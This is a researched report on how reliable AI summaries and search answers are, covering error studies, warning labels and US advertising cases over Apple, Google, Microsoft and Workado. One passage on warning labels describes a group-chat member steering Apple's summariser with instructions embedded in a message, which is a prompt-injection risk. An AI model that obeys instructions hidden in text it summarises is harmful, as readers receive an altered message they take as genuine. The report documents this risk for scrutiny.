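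Comparable figures for other phone and computer makers are scarce. Gemma3-1B is a model for developers, so its 6% isn't a figure for a feature on Google's phones. Pickr's *Apple's iOS 18.3 rolls out with less intelligence on news summaries* mentions faulty summaries of notes and email on Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra but gives no rate. Neither Samsung nor Microsoft seems to have published ratings like Apple's.

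### Whether a warning label helps

An iPhone marks summaries with a small icon and italic text. The red warning about news appears when the owner switches the feature on, and iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no other explicit warning after that. Someone who reads a false headline may therefore have seen the warning only once, months earlier.

A warning on every summary wouldn't do much more, because it would look the same on a correct summary and a false one. Readers who took it seriously would have to check every summary against the original. At Apple's rate for notifications, that means checking ten summaries to find one poor one. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* argues that very few people check AI output even when the small print tells them to. Labels do show readers that the words came from Apple's software and not from the BBC or a friend, but this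 protects the sender's reputation more than it keeps readers from believing something false.

A wrong summary does little harm if the reader uses it only to decide which chat to open first, because they will soon see the original messages. It does more harm when it looks complete and the reader swipes it away. In the invented family chat, a relative who read that Dad was leaving hospital might not open the chat, and might drive there for nothing.

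Other remedies would act before the summary reaches the reader. Willison (2024) argued that it is irresponsible to let a model summarise headlines without human review. Nobody can review private messages that way, but a news headline is already a summary that a person wrote and an editor could check. A phone could therefore show the latest headline in full. Apple could also run a check like its training filter on the phone and show the original text when a summary doesn't follow from it. This would take extra time and battery power, and a small checking model would still miss some errors.

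Labels protect readers least when someone wants the summary to be wrong. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out that makers of secure messaging apps promise to deliver exactly what the sender wrote, and that a wrong summary can have the same effect as altering the message in transit. A member of a group chat might deliberately cause a wrong summary by writing a message that steers the model. Apple's small model tended to follow instructions in the text it was summarising. Apple has described how it trained the model against this, but has not published how often it still happens. Scammers may benefit without trying to steer the model. Startup Daily's *Apple pulled its news AI after it went rogue* reports complaints that the feature treated scam messages as legitimate. A fluent ten-word summary leaves out the bad spelling and odd phrasing that might have made the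 reader suspicious.

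## Written answers in search engines and chatbots

Written answers in search engines and chatbots condense web pages that the user has usually never seen. Their mistakes are therefore harder to notice than those in a phone's notification summary, which condenses messages the owner can open and read. Google shows its version, AI Overviews, above the list of links. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and other chatbots write similar answers inside a conversation.

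### From a question to an answer with links

Suppose someone asks, "Can I get money back if my flight was three hours late?" The software turns the question into one or more searches, such as "flight delay compensation three hours". It fetches pages from the results and adds their text to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, with links beside the sentences to the pages the information supposedly came from. Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use facts from current pages rather than only what it learned in training.

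In a chatbot, a search often runs only if the model makes a tool call. If the model answers without searching, it has no information about anything that happened after its training ended.

Google shows AI Overviews for only some searches. A custom version of Gemini writes them, working with Google's ranking system and its database of facts. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. A typical overview had eight links. Almost 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

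### Four ways to get an answer wrong

The search can turn up a poor page. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. The search can also favor English-language sources. In an audit of six chatbots, Stanford HAI found that nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, even though most of the news services the audit covered publish in other languages.

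A model can also misreport a reliable source. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to stop fentanyl trafficking. An AI Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft flew around the Moon without entering orbit.

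Other answers are out of date. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named him as the current pope, though Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Sometimes the cited page is old. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006.

A link may not support the sentence beside it. An overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Such a sentence may still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the link. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini have also produced links with plausible addresses for pages that didn't exist.

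Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites had little to do with how well those sites supported the claims, so better sources alone won't solve these problems.

### The broadcasters' study

The EBU ran its study with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (a search product built around written answers) the same 30 news questions. They took these questions from real audience searches and did not pick them for difficulty. Some broadcasters added local questions. In total, 271 journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers, and the main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

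The broadcasters used the free versions with their default settings between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. AI companies have since replaced these models, so the results describe the products as they were in mid-2025.

The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They assessed its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the source lacked. On each point they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and minor otherwise. A significant issue on any point counted against the whole answer. Project teams then checked that clear evidence supported each significant issue.

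By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. If minor issues also count, 81% of answers had a problem.

Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different source. But leaving aside misquotations, Gemini had the fewest answers with significant accuracy problems, 94 out of 675. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant issues would fall from 45% to about 34%.

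The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse than it would in normal use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, something few people include when they ask for news. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to this request by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles.

Results varied widely by topic. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had the most trouble with changing numbers and complicated timelines.

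The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. As The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports, 45 journalists assessed answers to 100 questions, and 51% of the answers had significant issues. That share fell to 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop is too large to be due to chance. The share of answers with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance.

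The two rounds also used different versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The first used paid versions and the second used free ones, which might have been expected to do worse. But the second round had fewer questions about developing stories, which should have made it easier. The assistants probably did improve, but by how much is uncertain. They also declined to answer less often, which can increase the number of errors if they attempt questions they should have declined.

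### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Testers who ask each question only once can miss answers that change from day to day. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions daily for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

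The evaluation judged the chatbots on five criteria: accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, materially consistent answers, and fair treatment of civic questions. The results were mixed, but many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions.

Chatbots repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current, which can matter a lot to someone checking what benefits they can claim. Several also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In an invented example, a chatbot tells a reader in Glasgow "You have to pay for prescriptions" and links to an English health service page. The page supports the sentence, which is true for many people in England, but prescriptions are free in Scotland.

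Full Fact found only a handful of clear failures of consistency, though in one a model stopped giving a coherent answer. The Open Data Institute reached a harsher conclusion in its own benchmark of questions about British government services, describing "extremely high variance" in every model it tested. It also found that models became less accurate when researchers gave them example answers to follow, a common technique for improving results.

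### Propaganda claims

Some people fear that governments could fill the web with false stories for AI systems to repeat. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots handle such stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

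They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three displayed. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard.

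In comparing chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so it passed if it had one link that didn't, even one the user might never open. The chatbots failed less often even under this rule, which was generous to the search engines.

The AI summaries above the search results did worse. They usually debunked the stories, but they failed outright more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews were mostly right, Bing's summaries were mostly wrong, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

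Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Google is right that a failure rate on propaganda claims is a poor guide to ordinary searches, but its argument about context is weaker. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

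Microsoft replied that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. The failed searches that NPR sent to the company no longer produce a summary, but similar searches may still fail.

A year earlier, NewsGuard found false information in one in three answers from ten chatbots (Desmarais, 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*). The 2026 result looks better, but it isn't strong evidence of progress because the questions, scoring and set of chatbots were different.

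### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

The best-known figures come from Oumi, an AI start-up that analysed Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

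In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Oumi's own account of the study, Webb (2026) explains the grading. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. A second model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the passages Google had linked to. People then checked a small sample of both models' verdicts. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews in the detailed results, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had links that supported every claim. Another 52% were right but had at least one unsupported claim.

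Oumi could compare both versions of Gemini on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. (Some news reports give the last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 answers.) The newer model was at least as accurate on these questions, but its answers were harder to check.

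Google said the analysis had "serious holes". It argued that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for, and it prefers a smaller version that its own staff have checked. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That answers the objection about errors fairly well, but not the one about ordinary searches, since both versions consist of hard trivia.

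Oumi's method also had a weakness that Google could have stressed more. Oumi assumed that Gemini had seen only the linked passage, the page title and the address, so a claim counted as unsupported even if the evidence was further down the same page.

Xu and colleagues avoided both problems. They used searches that were trending on Google and compared the overviews with the full text of the cited pages. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, and a model from xAI checked each one. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims: they didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. When people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98. But more than half of the trending searches were about sport, so this sample isn't typical either. Google responded that overviews sometimes combine information from several pages.

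These rates are hard to turn into a number of wrong answers. Popular Science's *Study* estimates tens of millions of questionable answers an hour, based on Google's expected five trillion searches in 2026. That is about 571 million searches an hour, so if 9% of all searches produced a wrong answer, there would be about 51 million an hour. But if overviews appear for only 13.7% of searches, as they did for the trending ones, the figure drops to about 7 million. Both figures assume that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

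### Health and money

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. The doctors had designed the scoring lists for chatbots, which write longer answers. When a question called for emergency care, the overviews gave suitably urgent advice 94.9% of the time.

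For 2,065 overviews, the doctors had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The more worrying result is that 22.2% of these overviews contained such a claim. That is at least 13% of all the overviews in the study, though it isn't the error rate for ordinary health searches, which are usually much shorter and simpler.

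Links did little to help readers spot bad answers. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had links, after a correction for the checking model's mistakes. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and the 9% with no links scored about the same. Gemini may write largely from its training and add links afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues could not tell. Overviews were more likely to lack links when a question was long or high-risk.

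The studies of trending searches and health questions reached different conclusions about the quality of the sources cited in overviews. For trending searches, Xu and colleagues rated the cited websites as more credible than the ordinary results. For health questions, the cited pages scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures, and they included more commercial health sites and fewer hospitals and government services. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, while the health study rated individual pages. Google's ordinary ranking is also unusually strict for health topics.

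The British consumer group Which? found potentially expensive errors in AI tools' answers about money and consumer rights. Meta AI gave the wrong time limits and the wrong amount for flight-delay compensation, so a passenger with a three-hour delay might have claimed too little or not at all. Copilot wrongly stated that people are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT described travel insurance as compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but it is compulsory only for people who need a visa, which UK residents don't. Which? ranked Perplexity highest and Meta AI lowest. ChatGPT, the most popular tool in its survey, came second from last.

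### Why the percentages disagree

Two tests of chatbots on election questions show that the failure rate depends heavily on how strictly answers are judged. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers about voting in the United States were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but the institute judged that only 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. The rest of the 29% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company, failed 90% of election answers on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

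| Test | Product and date | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Four free assistants, May–June 2025 | News | Any significant issue | 45% of answers |
| EBU | The same | The same | Significant inaccuracy | 20% of answers |
| NPR | Six chatbots, July 2026 | Propaganda claims | No full debunking | About 25% of answers |
| Webb | AI Overviews, February 2026 | Hard trivia | Wrong answer | 9% of answers |
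| Webb | The same | The same | Wrong answer or any unsupported claim | 61% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Claim without support | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | Health | Linked statement without support | About 43% of linked statements |

The figures differ most according to whether they count sourcing problems. Counting them raises Oumi's figure from 9% to 61% and accounts for much of the gap between 20% and 45% in the broadcasters' study. The lower figures are more relevant to someone who only wants the answer, and the higher ones to someone who plans to rely on the links to check it.

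Failure rates also depend on whether a study counts answers or claims, since a low rate per claim can mean a high rate per answer. The overviews for trending searches contained about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims lacked support and the failures were spread at random, 22% of overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹³). In practice failures tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher.

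The result can also depend on the grader. Agnoli and colleagues had people recheck 100 statements that an earlier version of Oumi's model had assessed. The model rated 54 of them as supported, while the people rated 67 as supported. The study's health questions were also long, averaging 44 words, and the pages supported fewer statements when the question was more complex.

The model version probably explains less of the difference between test results than the choice of questions does. The switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 raised accuracy on SimpleQA by six percentage points, while the choice of news question in the broadcasters' study changed the failure rate by almost 40 points. A newer percentage is therefore evidence of progress or decline only if the questions and the marking stayed the same.

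These figures don't show how people would have done without AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this for four political issues and found that people who researched an issue with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as people who used an internet search. Written answers can therefore have many faults and still be about as informative as a search, at least on subjects like these.

### What the companies promise

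Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Measurements show that most of the cited websites appear on the first page of results, but the cited pages often don't support the overview's text.

Google also says that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". According to TechSpot, Google's internal tests found that Gemini 3 gave false information 28% of the time without search, while Oumi found 9% of overviews to be wrong. The two tests may have used different questions, but searching very likely removes many errors. Google's third claim, that it shows overviews where it has "high confidence" in their quality, is harder to accept for health, because overviews appeared for nearly all of the doctors' questions and 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions had no links.

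Other companies mostly describe their aims. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to give accurate and balanced information, and OpenAI pointed to its policy that models should rely on evidence and reliable sources. Neither statement includes an error rate that outsiders could check.

The companies also rely on warnings. Google puts "AI responses may include mistakes" under its overviews, and Microsoft encourages people to check the sources, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The Australian research centre ADM+S reports that a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, despite the company's argument that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

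## How vendors make their claims and how the claims are checked

An advertisement can mislead people without containing a false sentence. Suppose a video shows someone asking a phone when a friend's flight lands, and the phone answers in two seconds. The footage may be real, but the company may have filmed the request ten times and kept the only take that worked, cut out fifteen seconds of silence, or used software that customers won't get for another year. The company may even disclose this in the small print.

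Two American bodies have examined claims about AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the government's consumer protection regulator, and its final orders have the force of law. The National Advertising Division (NAD) is part of a self-regulation system that the advertising industry set up in 1971. It opens cases on its own initiative or after a complaint, but it can only recommend changes. Buyers and investors can also sue, as both have done over Siri.

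### What the US rules require

*Apple Intelligence* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) decision on how Apple advertised the features of that name, sets out the main rules. NAD judges the overall impression that an advertisement's words and pictures create together. The advertiser has to support every message that people would reasonably take from the advertisement, including unintended ones, so it can't defend the advertisement just by showing that each sentence is true.

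Advertisers also need substantiation, meaning they must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The standard is a "reasonable basis", and how much evidence that takes depends on factors that date from a 1972 FTC case, including the type of product and claim, how much a true claim would benefit consumers, how much harm a false one would do, how easy it is to gather evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. Evidence about a voice assistant is fairly easy to gather, since a company can run the same thousand requests every night.

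The factors don't specify how many attempts a success rate should be based on, or whether an average is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

Boasting, which lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence because reasonable buyers don't take it as a statement of fact. Apple's website promised "fun, original images in seconds". "Fun" is a matter of taste, but anyone can check "in seconds" with a timer. Other words are harder to classify. "Seamlessly" sounds like a boast, but when Microsoft used it to describe its Copilot assistant, NAD took it to mean that actions across apps would run without interruption and with fewer manual steps. NAD attorney Protzmann, in *AI Washing and the Law*, warns that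 regulators now pursue exaggerations about AI that people once dismissed as puffery.

Small print can add detail to a claim but can't contradict its main message. It also has to be close to the claim, easy to read and hard to miss.

### Apple's "Available Now"

Apple began selling the iPhone 16 in September 2024. Its web page for Apple Intelligence had the words "Available Now" at the top, above descriptions of the features, but none of these features was on the phone at launch. The first ones arrived on 28 October, and the image tools and the link to ChatGPT followed on 11 December. Priority Notifications, which moves important alerts to the top of the stack, came on 31 March 2025. The page also described the new Siri, which didn't reach the public until September 2026.

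NAD opened a case on its own initiative. Apple submitted demonstrations, support pages and press releases to show what the features did, but the disputed claim was about their availability. Apple also pointed to a footnote that led to a line at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months."

NAD found that the claims about the image tools, ChatGPT and Priority Notifications lacked support when Apple first made them. It considered the footnote too hard to notice, and the claims didn't link to the press releases or support pages. These disclosures also contradicted the headline. NAD cited its earlier decision on AT&T's internet service, in which it held that when something is "less available than available", the main claim has to include the limit.

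During the inquiry, Apple told NAD that the new Siri would be late. It added a bold notice under each Siri claim saying that the feature was still in development, and NAD accepted the notice. Apple also permanently withdrew a commercial called "More Personal Siri", so NAD never decided whether it accurately showed what Siri could do at the time.

Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since arrived but said it would follow the recommendations, according to *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), a release from BBB National Programs, which runs NAD. The decision is dated 10 April 2025, about seven months after the phone went on sale, so early buyers had already paid. By that date, every challenged feature except the new Siri was available.

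### Google's edited demonstration

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video in which it seemed to recognise drawings, interpret gestures and spot a sleight-of-hand trick. Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* reports that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Viewers who expanded the description below the video could read that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity" and follow a link to a blog post about how Google had made it.

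The National Advertising Division (NAD) asked whether a video demonstrating Google Gemini accurately showed how, and how quickly, it responded to spoken and video prompts. Google agreed to unlist the video so that people would see it only alongside a blog post, and NAD closed the case without ruling on the claims. Google said it was "pleased to accept" this outcome (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024).

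The case therefore produced no finding that Google deceived anyone. But viewers can't tell from the word "shortened" whether a reply took three seconds or thirty, and speed is part of what people want from an assistant. Reviewers of Alexa+ and the new Siri have complained about waits that such editing would hide.

Even if a demonstration showed the full delay, viewers wouldn't know how many takes the company needed. NAD's rules apply here too, because they require reliable testing to support a demonstration of performance. A caption such as "worked in 93 of 100 attempts" would show viewers how often the feature worked, but advertisers have little reason to volunteer one.

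### Microsoft's productivity figures

Microsoft advertised figures from its own workplace study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. It said that 67% of users reported being more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) explains that NAD considered the study a poor fit for the claim because it measured perceived productivity, while the advertising conveyed an objective gain. The percentages may accurately reflect what users said. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

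People can feel faster without being faster, for example if they forget the time they spent correcting a draft. The rise from 67% to 75% is also hard to interpret, because people who don't find the assistant helpful may stop using it. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant and 67 of them say it makes them more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it, the share among those who remain is 67 out of 89, or 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. It is unclear whether anything like this happened in Microsoft's study, but readers can't rule it out from an advertisement that gives only the percentages.

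NAD found reasonable support for several of Microsoft's other claims, including those about summarising and drafting text. Copilot had limits that the advertising didn't mention, but NAD decided that these didn't affect how people used it. Microsoft also had evidence that Copilot helped users "get up to speed in less time".

NAD did object to the claims about Business Chat, a part of the product that couldn't create a document in another application without manual steps. Because Microsoft called everything Copilot, customers might not have known that Business Chat did less than the assistant inside Word. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to clarify its claims.

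### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The choice of training text explains much of the failure. Workado said that the tool had learned from blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The FTC alleged that it was trained only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model itself, and quoted an advertisement in which Workado claimed that the product "can transform AI text into undetectable AI content".

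Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its AI detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

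An average success rate can hide frequent failures on some kinds of request, even when the test includes every kind. Suppose 90% of the requests to a voice assistant are timers and other simple commands, and 10% involve several steps. If the assistant succeeds with 99% of the simple requests and 59% of the others, its average is 95%. An advertiser could truthfully print "95% success" over a picture of someone making a request with several steps, even though the assistant fails at about two in five of those requests.

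*The Ad Standard* (January 2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that the FTC set aside an AI-related order it had made final in 2024, so the Workado order doesn't mean that US enforcement is steadily getting stricter.

### The Siri settlement

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the company announced that the new Siri would be late. The court later combined his case with seven similar ones. According to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), the buyers argued that Apple's advertising had led them to pay a premium for their iPhones. They had to show only that the phones were worth less than they had paid.

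Apple asked the court to dismiss the case that September. It argued that the delay concerned just two features, awareness of personal context and control inside apps, and "cannot support" the buyers' "sweeping claims", according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025). Apple also said the buyers had not shown that they relied on anything misleading. According to Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, Apple also argued that it had announced a gradual rollout from the start and had already delivered nearly two dozen other features.

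The weakness in Apple's argument is that some features matter more to buyers than others. Apple had given Siri its own commercial, and a tool for making emoji doesn't replace an assistant that can find a flight in someone's mail. But the buyers also faced a difficulty, because people choose a phone for many reasons, which makes it hard to put a price on one missing function.

After three mediation sessions, the two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million and admits no wrongdoing. The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model there, other than for resale, between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Claimants must confirm that they expected a Siri feature and didn't get it. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million, while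 TidBITS counted about 37 million devices.

The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it rises to as much as $95 if few people claim and falls if many do. Legal fees and administration costs come out of the fund first. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, cites TidBITS's calculation that the payment would be $25 with about 7 million claims and $95 with about 1.8 million. By either figure, buyers would share a little over $170 million. If the owners of all 37 million devices claimed, each would get less than $5.

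The buyers' lawyers said in November that people would probably get at least $61.06 per phone, the amount by which their experts think buyers overpaid. The settlement can pay that much only because most people won't claim. At that rate it covers almost 3 million phones, or about 8% of the 37 million eligible. The overpayment on all of them would be about $2.3 billion, nine times the settlement. The $61.06 estimate comes from the buyers' side, and no court will test it because the case settled.

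Judge Noël Wise gave preliminary approval to Apple's $250 million Siri settlement in July 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid* reports that the judge rejected an argument that the deal lumped together buyers whose claims had very different values. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, object or opt out. The final approval hearing is set for 24 February 2027, and MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that payments are expected to begin several months after that. None of the money can go back to Apple unless the settlement falls through.

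### What investors allege

South Korea's National Pension Service leads a separate case against Apple on behalf of people who bought its shares between May 2024 and May 2025. The 215-page complaint, which their law firm Kessler Topaz summarises in *Apple, Inc*, alleges that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" of the new Siri when it announced the features, and that its videos were mock-ups of technology that didn't exist. The case also concerns Apple's compliance with a court order about its App Store, so only part of the claimed losses relates to Siri.

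In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss this case too. It argued that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). It also called it a "massive and unsupported leap" to blame fraud for temporary falls in its share price, according to The Star's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). Both sides have finished their written arguments, but the judge doesn't appear to have ruled.

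According to the buyers' settlement, the exchange of evidence confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the features. This small piece of evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that Apple had nothing, and it fits Apple's account that working software produced the videos. But lawyers for both sides negotiated the wording, and it doesn't give a date by which anything worked. A judgment in the investors' case could resolve more, if the case gets that far.

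### Warnings and terms of service

Vendors sometimes advertise AI features confidently while warning inside the product that they may make mistakes. Apple promised that Siri would "seamlessly take action in and across apps", but warned on the settings page for its notification summaries that they might contain errors. Google describes AI Overviews as backed up by top web results, but prints "AI responses may include mistakes" underneath them.

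A warning that an AI feature may make mistakes is true whether the feature fails once in 10,000 attempts or half the time, so it gives buyers little help in choosing between products. A more useful notice would name a specific weakness, such as that the assistant often misses older messages. Vendors could write such notices because they can see which requests fail.

Terms of service are even further removed from the advertising than footnotes are. People usually see them while setting up a product they have already bought, and few read them. NAD gave Apple no credit for accurate support pages that were separate from its claims, and by the same reasoning, a sentence in the terms shouldn't excuse a misleading headline. The terms may still matter in a dispute over what a company owes a customer.

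Rulings on the advertising of these features are harder to find in the UK, the EU and Australia than in the US. The Munich judgment against Google over AI Overviews is about the answers themselves, not how Google advertised them. But if other courts follow it, companies won't be able to use a general warning to shift responsibility for errors to the user.

### Why companies announce early

The buyers and investors suing Apple over Siri describe strong commercial reasons to announce features early, though they have a financial interest in the case. According to the buyers' complaint, quoted by Legal Reader, Apple wanted to persuade customers to upgrade "at a premium price" and to stand out from competitors that seemed to be winning in AI. The investors allege that market pressure for a major AI announcement was growing before Apple's June 2024 conference.

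The investors also point out that after the delay, Morgan Stanley downgraded Apple, citing survey data which suggested that fewer people would upgrade to the iPhone 16 without the new Siri. If the survey was right, the promise of the feature had been helping to sell phones. The survey doesn't show how many, because people's answers about a future purchase only roughly predict what they will buy.

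Subscriptions create a similar incentive. Amazon includes Alexa+ with Prime membership, so a more impressive assistant gives people another reason to keep paying. Microsoft launched 365 Copilot for businesses, which probably explains why it advertised productivity more than fun. Companies that have to justify paying for an assistant want a figure for its benefits, and a survey can produce one much sooner than a careful test.

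The penalties are small and slow by comparison. NAD recommended changes to Apple's advertising only after months of sales. The buyers' settlement, if the judge approves it, will pay out nearly three years after the announcement and cost Apple less than $7 for each phone it covers. If the promised features raised the average price people were willing to pay by more than that, Apple still made money from the claims, before lawyers' fees and the damage to its reputation. That damage could well exceed the settlement, but nobody seems to have measured it.

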